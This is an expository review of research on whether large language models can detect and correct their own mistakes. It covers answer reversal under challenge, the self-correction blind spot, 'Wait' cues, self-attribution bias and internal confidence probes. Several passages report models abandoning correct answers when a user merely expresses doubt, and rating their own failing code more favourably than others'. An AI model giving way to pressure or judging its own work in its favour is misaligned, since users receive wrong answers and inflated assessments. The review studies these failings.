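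A chatbot user who asks "are you sure?" only after noticing a mistake can easily overestimate the model's ability to correct itself. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give an extreme example. GPT-4-turbo judged whether 250 logical arguments were valid and got 66 per cent right. When told to think again carefully, it changed 98 per cent of its wrong answers, and each change was a correction because there were only two options. But it also changed 83 per cent of its right answers, so its overall accuracy dropped to 45 per cent. Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its handler.

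Reviewing everything raises accuracy only if the mistakes fixed outnumber the right answers spoiled, that is, if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If a model is 80 per cent accurate, reviewing its answers raises accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95 per cent accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 19. A good model can therefore be fairly good at telling its wrong answers from its right ones and still become less accurate by reviewing them. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o changed 29 per cent of its wrong answers and only 11.3 per cent of its right ones on a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, but its accuracy still fell from 84.1 to 79.2 per cent.

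A model with more mistakes to fix can gain accuracy by revising its answers, even if it turns many right answers into wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with publicly available weights. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 25.5 points on GSM8K even though its revisions made 19.1 per cent of its right answers wrong.

If the model is asked to check its answer repeatedly, and $f$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes, accuracy settles at $f/(f+b)$ wherever it started. For the model in the example, this is 75 per cent.

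Suppose a model ignores its first answer and samples a new one from the same output distribution, with probability $p$ of being right. It goes from right to wrong with probability $p(1-p)$ and from wrong to right with probability $(1-p)p$. These are equal, so on average its accuracy doesn't change. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after it reviewed its answers, so the review must have pushed it away from answers it would otherwise have given.

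### How the wording changes the answer

Huang and colleagues explain the fall by pointing out that a request for a review is an additional prompt. A model with a good opening prompt already gives about the best answer it can. The request adds text but no information about the question, and the new answer has to fit the added text as well as the question. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 was asked what a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. The next prompt told it to review its answer "and find problems", which implied that there were some. GPT-3.5 accordingly began its reply by admitting a mistake in the calculation, though it had made none.

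If models revise their answers because of the prompt, changing the wording of the challenge should change how often they switch. Pawitan and Holmes tested this with 187 questions about causation. One prompt was "Please think again carefully." Another began with an explanation that the researchers always ask models to double-check their answers. In a third condition, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100 before it received the prompt with the explanation. The figures are the percentages of answers each model changed.

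| Model | Think again | With explanation | After stating confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 61 | 50 | 33 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 87 | 71 | 1 |

These differences are hard to attribute to anything that happened during the models' first answers. Later text can't alter earlier hidden states, so any trace the first answer left was the same under all three conditions, apart from slight randomness between runs. Having Mistral write down a confidence score, usually 95 or more, was enough to take it from almost always switching its answer to almost never switching. The high score was now part of the text, and switching immediately afterward would have fitted badly with it.

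The prompt's wording might only determine how many answers a model changes, while an internal trace influences which ones. Similarly, a nervous student may change more answers than a stubborn one, even if both are equally good at sensing their mistakes. The wording effects are strong evidence that text drives much of the switching, but they don't show whether a trace helps select the answers.

Zhang and colleagues studied how Llama 3 8B processes a challenge by translating the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the two answers. These probabilities developed across the layers almost the same way after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." The average divergence between the two conditions was 0.0186, where zero means identical, compared with 0.1074 between "Are you sure?" and the original attempt. In this model, at least, a neutral-sounding question seems to act much like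 a denial. Repeating the original question after the challenge reduced the share of right answers that models overturned, from 11.3 to 6 per cent for GPT-4o and from 34 to 23.1 per cent for GPT-3.5.

The wording most likely to make a model abandon a right answer varies by model. Llama 3.1 8B overturned 58.8 per cent of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and 67.3 per cent after "You are wrong". GPT-4o gave way less often to "You are wrong" than to "Are you sure?", doing so in 5.3 per cent of cases after the former. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that bare doubt moved a small Qwen model more than appeals to authority or emotion did, whereas a small Llama model gave way most readily to emotional appeals. Both abandoned over 40 per cent of their right answers under pressure and corrected at most 14 per cent of their wrong ones.

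A challenge can suggest an answer as well as express disagreement, and *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the two effects. For short factual questions, the suggested answer accounted for almost all of the challenge's effect. Challenges without a suggested answer made some right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones.

More recent models vary widely in how they respond to being questioned. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" raised one model's correct answers from 169 to 174 and cut another's from 133 to 67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected ten wrong answers and changed nine right ones to wrong. Developers can probably train models to give way much less often. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on just ten examples of keeping a right answer under challenge, it overturned none of its right answers on the yes-or-no questions.

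### Choosing among one's own answers

A model reviewing its own answer has to judge the old answer and also produce a new one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested the judging alone. They had a model answer the same question several times, then showed it the question with its own answers listed as options and asked it to pick the best. They compared the score of the chosen answers with the score of answers drawn at random from the same lists. The two scores would be the same if the model picked blindly.

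The study covered 14 models, from Phi-3 mini and several sizes of Llama 2 and 3 to GPT-4-turbo, on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of 56 comparisons, choosing an answer was not significantly better than drawing one at random. The two exceptions were small gains on trivia questions, by Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5. The stronger models tended to do slightly better. GPT-4-turbo, for instance, went from 77.4 to 79.1 per cent on truthfulness, while Llama 2 7B fell from 37.1 to 20.2 per cent on trivia.

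When a model gets over 90 per cent right, most of its candidate answers agree, so choosing among them can improve accuracy only a little. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 had more room to improve. Huang and colleagues had it answer the GSM8K problems repeatedly and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 76.7 per cent with one answer to 82.5 with three and 88.2 with nine. When copies of the model debated their answers instead, accuracy with nine responses was only 83 per cent. Counting votes, a mechanical procedure outside the model, thus gave more accurate results than the models' own discussion did with the same number of responses.

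Jang concluded from the rhyming poem that models can criticise text better than they can generate it. That may hold for rhymes, which are easy to spot, but these results show that it doesn't hold in general for trivia or school mathematics, at least for the models that Jiang and colleagues tested.

### Repeating the same mistake

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions, rather than answer fixed questions. In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new item had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing item. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3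 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's reasoning model.

Three language models judged the items. Whenever an item failed, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again. The share of valid items rose from 23 to 44 per cent. But the models retried only failed items, so the score could not fall, which is the same flaw as in reviewing with an answer key.

The results can be roughly compared with simply trying again. About 27 per cent of the failed items became valid on the second attempt, slightly more than the 23 per cent of items that were valid on the first. The two versions of the task had different results. When the models had to invent items, retries succeeded about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for first attempts. When they had to find and adapt existing trick questions, retries succeeded about 44 per cent of the time, compared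 with 29 per cent for first attempts. Retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of written advice.

In 85 per cent of the cases where a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first. Chance alone would give about 75 per cent, because a few kinds of failure were common. In one case o4-mini proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads spreading over a lake, and wrongly claimed that it was not part of the test. On the second attempt it proposed the same puzzle with the same justification. The model mentioned the rule against copying in its reasoning, but the rule did not affect its choice.

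### Where checking is easier than answering

Self-review works much better when a wrong answer is easy to recognise. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of task, including satisfiability problems (SAT), where the model has to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that all of the formula's many small conditions hold. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions in turn.

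Every model improved on SAT after reviewing its answers, without any outside feedback:

| Model | First answer (% correct) | After review (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 |

Mistral changed about 6 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, and Claude Haiku changed none. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku got about 38 per cent of its right answers wrong on review and fixed about 20 per cent of its wrong ones, and its score fell by half a point. Across the BBEH tasks, the average gain from review tended to be larger where two other language models rated the answers easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65).

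In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and not to others. There is no simple way to verify a clue. When asked to review its clue, Claude Haiku changed it in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell. A model that changes nearly every clue can't be picking out the bad ones, even if it has information about which ones are bad.

The SAT results refute the general claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning without help. But a model could get these results without inspecting its own predictions, since the formula and the proposed setting are both in the text, where any reader can check them. The review also gives the model more computation, and Stav and colleagues did not compare it with other uses of the same amount, such as taking a majority vote.

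### Detecting, locating and correcting

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separated three abilities that a successful review may combine: detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the faulty step, and producing a correct solution. Li gave 500 of the harder GSM8K problems to DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, then tested each model on the problems it had got wrong.

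| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Detected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |

The weaker models fixed a larger share of their errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Li argues that strong models avoid the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are deeper, such as misunderstanding the problem. The models themselves classified 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors as slips in calculation, against 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. Li's explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so the uncertainty ranges for the three correction rates overlap, and nobody checked the models' classifications by hand.

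Claude corrected 43 wrong solutions but had called only 15 wrong, so at least 28 of its corrections were to solutions it had not flagged when asked. It could do this by solving the problem again, without first recognising an error. GPT-3.5, by contrast, called most of its wrong solutions wrong but could not repair them. When shown the step they had themselves identified as faulty, GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.

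Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so the figures do not include false alarms. A model that called every solution wrong would have detected 100 per cent of its errors. GPT-3.5's 81.5 per cent may therefore reflect an ability to recognise mistakes or just a tendency to call solutions wrong.

### What accuracy cannot settle

A model could know exactly which of its answers are wrong and still fail to improve them when asked to check. Suppose it answers 100 questions and has an internal record of exactly which 20 it got wrong. If it doesn't know the right answers to those 20, it can only replace them with other wrong answers, and its accuracy stays at 80 per cent. If the challenge also leads it to give up ten right answers, its accuracy falls to 70 per cent. An experimenter who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The poor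 results without an answer key are therefore evidence that self-correction doesn't improve answers, but much weaker evidence that models can't inspect their own predictions.

Several of the experiments could hardly have detected self-inspection. Jiang and colleagues listed a model's answers in a new prompt, and Li's prompts presented the solution as text to examine. When a model processes an answer in a new prompt, it computes new hidden states for those words in a different context, so any sign of uncertainty that depended on the original context is missing. These tests measure how well a model judges an answer by reading it, and a model could do that badly while still having some access to the states that produced the answer.

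## The same mistake presented as the model's own or as someone else's

A fairer test leaves the answer where the model wrote it. Markers in the model's input show which words come from the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool such as a calculator. An experimenter can therefore place the same mistake, word for word, in either the assistant's part of the conversation or someone else's.

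If a model inspects its own states, it should correct its own mistakes at least as often as a user's. It can read both, and for its own it also has internal traces of how it chose the words, such as a right answer that was almost as probable. If the prompt drives revision instead, the model should respond in whatever way usually follows similar text in its training data. Assistants in example conversations often correct a user's wrong statement but seldom contradict a sentence they have just written, so the model should leave its own mistakes uncorrected more often.

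### Inserting a wrong answer

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted mistakes into either the assistant's turn or the user's message and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The easiest of the three tests has 286 trivial questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, each with a wrong answer. The second has 1,313 school maths problems with solutions in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third has 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models actually made. In Tsui's example, when "The answer is 3" appeared in the assistant's turn, the model ended the turn without correcting it. When the same sentence appeared in the user's message, the model replied that it was wrong and gave 2.

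Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot. If $P_{\text{own}}$ is the model's accuracy when the mistake is in its own turn, and $P_{\text{user}}$ its accuracy when the mistake is in the user's message, then

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.7 per cent when the mistake was in the user's message and 42.7 per cent when it was in the model's own turn, a blind spot of 57 per cent. Its blind spot averaged 41.4 per cent over all three tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average for fourteen models with publicly available weights, none run as a reasoning model, was 64.5 per cent.

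The 64.5 per cent figure is a ratio, so it isn't the share of its own mistakes that a model misses in ordinary use. Tsui also took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's mistakes. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases. Models fail to correct most natural mistakes whether these are presented as their own or as a user's, perhaps because they lack the knowledge to do so.

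Tsui added "Wait" after the inserted mistake in the assistant's turn and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. The table gives the fourteen models' average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Mistake in user's message | Mistake in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School maths | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
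| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words shows where the mistake is. They make a correction a natural way to continue the sentence, so we would expect them to help if the prompt drives revision.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no correction words, whereas in two collections written by reasoning models it contains 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of these two reduced the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B by 76 per cent. Almost none of the examples were mathematical, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting errors rather than more mathematics.

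Tsui acknowledges a weakness in the design. The model starts a new reply when the mistake is in the user's message, but continues a reply it has already started when the mistake is in its own turn. The gap could therefore come from either the change of speaker or the change of position in the conversation.

The hidden states differ between the two arrangements. Tsui averaged them at the last token of the mistake in each arrangement, then subtracted the difference between the averages at layer 13 while Llama processed a mistake in its own turn. Accuracy on school maths rose from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent with the text unchanged, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. So an internal state does influence correction here, but it reflects the layout of the conversation, which the markers already show, and there is no sign that it tracks how doubtful the answer was. "Wait" barely moved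 the hidden states in this direction, so it must work mostly through a different mechanism.

### Moving a claim out of the model's reasoning

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked the model for a check in every condition, which removes one difference between Tsui's two arrangements. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the problems where the model carried on without correcting it. In the control condition, they then only told the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. In the other conditions, they repeated the false step, character for character, before that instruction. It appeared as a user's message (with or without "Wait" in front), as a calculator's output, or in a system message labelled as memory. The original step stayed in the model's reasoning in every condition.

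Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly identified the step as wrong. The table gives the percentage of replies that did so for some of the combinations, with 30 problems in each.

| Model and task | Audit only | User message | Tool output | "Memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
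| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

The study tested nine models in twelve combinations of model and task. In ten of the twelve, at least one new label produced a statistically significant rise, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine combinations remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the two with no significant rise even before the correction, the model had already flagged at least two thirds of the false steps in the control condition.

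Chen and colleagues tested whether a second copy helps simply by pointing to the faulty step. Repeating the step inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the rate only from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the "memory" copy. They also tested the effect of general distrust by telling Qwen that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, and it flagged none of the false steps.

The wording of the label also mattered. Qwen's rate rose to 33 per cent when the copy was in plain brackets and to 30 per cent when it was in a system message with a made-up tag. Only a meaningful tag raised it much further. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the role label, but in system messages the word "memory" evidently accounted for much of it.

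The models could also recover from a mistake without flagging it. In the control condition, Qwen flagged 16.7 per cent of the false steps but reached the right answer 76.7 per cent of the time, because it often redid the calculation without comment. No label changed final accuracy significantly. For Llama on arithmetic, the "memory" label produced the most flags and the lowest final accuracy, 56.7 per cent compared with 70 per cent in the control. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to treat part of their own reasoning as something they could name and reject.

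In Tsui's experiment, by contrast, the label and the added word "Wait" changed final answers. Both studies show that the models could recognise the mistake, and that the surrounding text controlled whether they used that ability or mentioned the mistake. But a correction after "Wait" is poor evidence of self-inspection, since any reader of the text can see that 1 + 1 is not 3.

### Work the model really produced

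Experimenters wrote or selected the mistakes in both main tests, so the models had no traces of having chosen them. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models instead rated code they had written. They gave the rating in the same reply as the code, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the code appeared in a user's message.

GPT-5's ratings were most accurate in the new conversation. Given one piece of code that passed its tests and one that failed, GPT-5 rated the passing one higher about 99 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 92 per cent in the next turn and 89 per cent in the same reply, mainly because GPT-5 rated its failing code higher in those two settings. When the code stays in the conversation that produced it, the model can attend to internal states close to those that produced the code. If those states contained a usable sign of doubt,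 the ratings should have been more accurate than in the new conversation. Such a sign may still have helped a little, but if so, the model's bias in favour of its own work outweighed it.

Explicitly telling a model that it had written the code hardly changed its ratings. The bias was also much weaker when the code in the assistant's turn came from another model, so something about a model's own writing affects its judgement. The model could be responding to a trace of having produced the code. But a model also assigns high probabilities to text like its own, and it could respond to that familiarity just by reading the code.

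### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical reason why producing a token might suppress detection of its error. They treat a model's own mistake as a small disturbance in its hidden state and ask whether the disturbance grows or fades as the model continues. Let $J_t$ be the matrix that turns a small change in the hidden state at one step into the resulting change at the next. Over $T$ steps the combined effect is

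$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t$$

The spectral radius $\rho(F_T)$, the size of this matrix's largest eigenvalue, determines whether a disturbance dies out when the matrix acts on it repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem is that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho(F_T) \ge 1$. They argue that the disturbance then pulls later predictions towards the mistake until the wrong continuation looks at least as likely as the right one. By contrast, a user's mistake arrives as text, and the model judges it from an undisturbed state. Petrova and Vejsiu report $\rho = 1.31$ and a blind spot of 64.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.74 and 7.4 per cent for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

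The theorem doesn't describe the experiment it is meant to explain. Tsui inserted the mistake as text in both conditions, and even a mistake a model generates itself goes back into the network as a token. The difference between a disturbance and a piece of text therefore can't account for the gap.

The explanation of "Wait" has a more serious problem. According to a second theorem, a word triggers correction if the relative size of the change it makes, $\kappa$, exceeds

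$$\kappa^{*} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so practically any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous there, but their first theorem places the blind spot in that same range. They reproduce the "Wait" result by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, where there is no blind spot to remove according to the same theorem. In the proof, they also derive that $\kappa$ must be below the threshold and then conclude that it must be above it. The reported link between $\rho$ and blind spots may be real, but the models with low $\rho$ also had a different kind of training, which Tsui's explanation already covers.

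### Corrections that nobody asked for

If the blind spot comes from training, other training should remove it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made an influential early attempt in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before this training, their model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6 per cent of a set of competition maths problems on its first attempt and 41.4 per cent on its second. Training it to imitate successful corrections achieved little, because the model learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged. When they trained it on a fixed set of mistakes, it got better at correcting those but worse at correcting new mistakes of its own.

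SCoRe trained the model on its own attempts, with extra reward for improving between the first and the second. Before this training, the model scored 11.2 points lower on its second attempt than on its first. Afterwards it scored about 4 points higher, an improvement of 15.6 points. Every second attempt still followed a written instruction that began "There might be an error in the solution above", so SCoRe taught the model to respond better to a critical prompt, but not to correct itself without one.

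Newer reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, can correct their own mistakes without an added cue such as "Wait". Their developers train them to write out long workings before they answer, and reward them when the final answer is right. In these workings, the models often write "wait" themselves and go back to an earlier step. Tsui found that they correct their own mistakes almost as often as the same mistakes presented as someone else's, and sometimes more often. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training, averaged 56.7 per cent on Tsui's tests when the mistake was in its own turn, and 90.2 per cent when Tsui added "Wait". DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8 per cent without the added word.

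The close match suggests that much of what reasoning training adds is a tendency to write the critical prompt that Tsui supplied by hand. Once the model has written "wait", ordinary prediction can explain the text that follows. Any self-inspection would have to happen earlier, in whatever leads the model to write "wait" at that point instead of continuing.

### What comes before "wait"

Reasoning models often seem to reconsider their answers out of habit. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), most passages in which they do so merely confirm the answer, and usually less than 2 per cent turn a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that "wait" can come before or after the jump in the right answer's probability, and that after the jump it usually introduces a double-check. In *Why Do Reasoning Models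 Lose Coverage?* (2026), whether the reasoning started with "Okay" or "Let" could also affect whether a model went back over its work.

Hidden states give some evidence that models don't write "wait" only out of habit. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their hidden states partway through the reasoning. On easy questions, the probes could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. But backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes' predictions shifted a lot. This link holds at the level of whole responses. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the shifts and the backtracking happen at the same moment, and a hard question could cause both.

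Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, changed the hidden states of a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They built a vector from the model's states about 8 to 13 tokens before it backtracked, and adding this vector made the model backtrack far more often. They could build nearly the same vector from the original Llama model, but adding it there had no such effect. Reasoning training had apparently connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. The vector from the original model did not directly favour words like "wait".

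This is evidence of an internal cause, but not yet of an internal signal that something is wrong. The vector's direction was active in much ordinary text and predicted backtracking poorly. Adding random noise to the hidden states also produced more "wait", which would be consistent with a simple mechanism that reacts to unusual activity. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found several kinds of cause in the same model. Strengthening some features of the hidden states led it to start over or express uncertainty, while strengthening others just made it repeat "wait". The second kind resembles Lindsey's example of the word "love", where an impulse to produce a word can occur without awareness of it.

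A model can revise its answer without being prompted by written criticism. Latent reasoning models do much of their reasoning in hidden states instead of writing it out. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such model settled on an answer and then switched in 32 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. These switches do not necessarily show that the model recognised its own mistake, because a computation can move from a shallow match to a better answer without representing the first answer as a mistake of its own.

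For a model's backtracking to count as self-inspection, its internal state before "wait" would have to differ between wrong steps and right ones that look just as plausible to another reader. Changing that state while keeping the text the same should also change whether the model backtracks. Ward and colleagues met the second condition in one small model, but their vector was too poor a predictor to meet the first.

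## Whether internal confidence decides which answers get revised

If a model retracts answers because some internal signal marks them as doubtful, it should revise mostly the answers it was unsure of, and do so more consistently than a reader would expect from the visible text. Testing this requires a measure of how sure the model was.

### Finding a signal of confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured confidence in two ways. In the first, a model answered a question, and a new prompt then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50 per cent were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But the model read its answer as text in a new prompt, so it could have judged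 someone else's answer the same way.

The second measure was P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of them would be right. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. After training on trivia, the largest model reached 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on school maths.

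A model can do well at predicting whether it knows an answer just by recognising hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models, A and B, trained on different text. On the questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 46 per cent and B's was 41. On those that only B got right, B's average was 48 and A's was 41. So P(IK) depended on what the particular model knew, but only slightly.

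*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) later found similar results using probes. The probes predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states as it read the question or another model's. Over the full test sets, the other model's states usually worked about as well, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states gave predictions an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. That makes sense if models store different facts but make errors on much the same mathematics.

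### Reading a signal and using it

Researchers train a probe with the answer key, so it can pick out a combination of numbers that the model never uses. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), probes reached 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the models' stated confidence was near chance. The hidden states therefore contained information that the models' reports did not reflect.

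To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) with Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and stated its confidence. Probes could read confidence from the hidden states at several positions after the answer. Altering the state at the newline just after the answer shifted the stated confidence. The same change one token later had no effect, although a probe could read confidence there too.

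They also moved the newline state from a question where Gemma was unsure into one where it was confident. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. This suggests that the newline state carries an evaluation of the answer as well as its content.

By contrast, altering the state just before the answer, which produces the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10 per cent of the variation in that confidence. Gemma therefore seems to compute its confidence mostly from the answer after it is finished, and hardly at all from the output distribution, where a 55-to-45 split would appear.

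### Which errors the model catches and changes

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026), by much the same Google DeepMind group, tested whether this signal also guides revision. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always taking the most probable token, and stated its confidence in each answer. In a second prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, Y or N. In a third, they showed it the question, the answer and the verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B. They also tested Gemma on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

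They measured the internal signal at the newline after the answer in the second prompt. The request to verify comes later, so the hidden state there can reflect the question and the answer but not the request. They trained probes on this state to predict the verdict, whether the model would change its answer, and whether the new answer would be right.

Gemma approved 98 per cent of its right answers, but also more than two thirds of its wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor at layer 30 of 62. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

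| What the researchers predicted | Answer's token probabilities | Stated confidence | All outputs combined | Newline probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

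For the verdict on all answers, the combined column also uses whether the first answer was right. For the last two rows, it also uses how strongly the model favoured Y over N.

Token probabilities barely predicted which of its wrong answers Gemma would catch, whereas the newline state predicted this very well. The probe's advantage in predicting changes was small, because the strength of the verdict already predicted them. Only the probe did better than chance at predicting which changes would succeed, with a modest score of 0.61. Qwen's score was 0.68. On MNLI it was 0.86, but MNLI leaves only two labels to choose from after a wrong answer.

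The researchers checked whether simple features of the text could explain these results, but word frequencies and lengths predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.56. This is a weak baseline, because another language model could use far more of the information in the same question and answer. Hidden states may also add less than these figures suggest when the target is whether an answer is right. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding them to a detector that already used the models' outputs raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06.

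The third prompt also makes it harder to link the signal to revision, because it included the model's own verdict. Gemma changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had marked N, and 27 per cent of those it had marked Y. A different answer is the natural continuation after a written "N", just as Mistral's written confidence score made it keep its answers. The wrong answers Gemma had marked Y are better evidence, because they all had the same written verdict. Among these, the probe predicted which ones would change with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the model's outputs.

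Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent over the whole procedure. Kumaran and colleagues argue that random sampling can't explain the gain, since the model always chose the most probable token. But the first prompt forbade reasoning, while the third did not, and the second answers often included some. Part of the gain may come from that reasoning.

### Testing cause

To test whether the newline state affects the verdict, the researchers replaced the network's input representations of the answer's words with an average over many answers. Gemma's sensitivity fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where zero means it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. They then restored only the hidden state at the newline, copying it from an undisturbed run of the same question. Doing this at layer 30 brought sensitivity back to 0.89, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Restoring the state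 at the next token instead had no effect, although probes could read the verdict there too.

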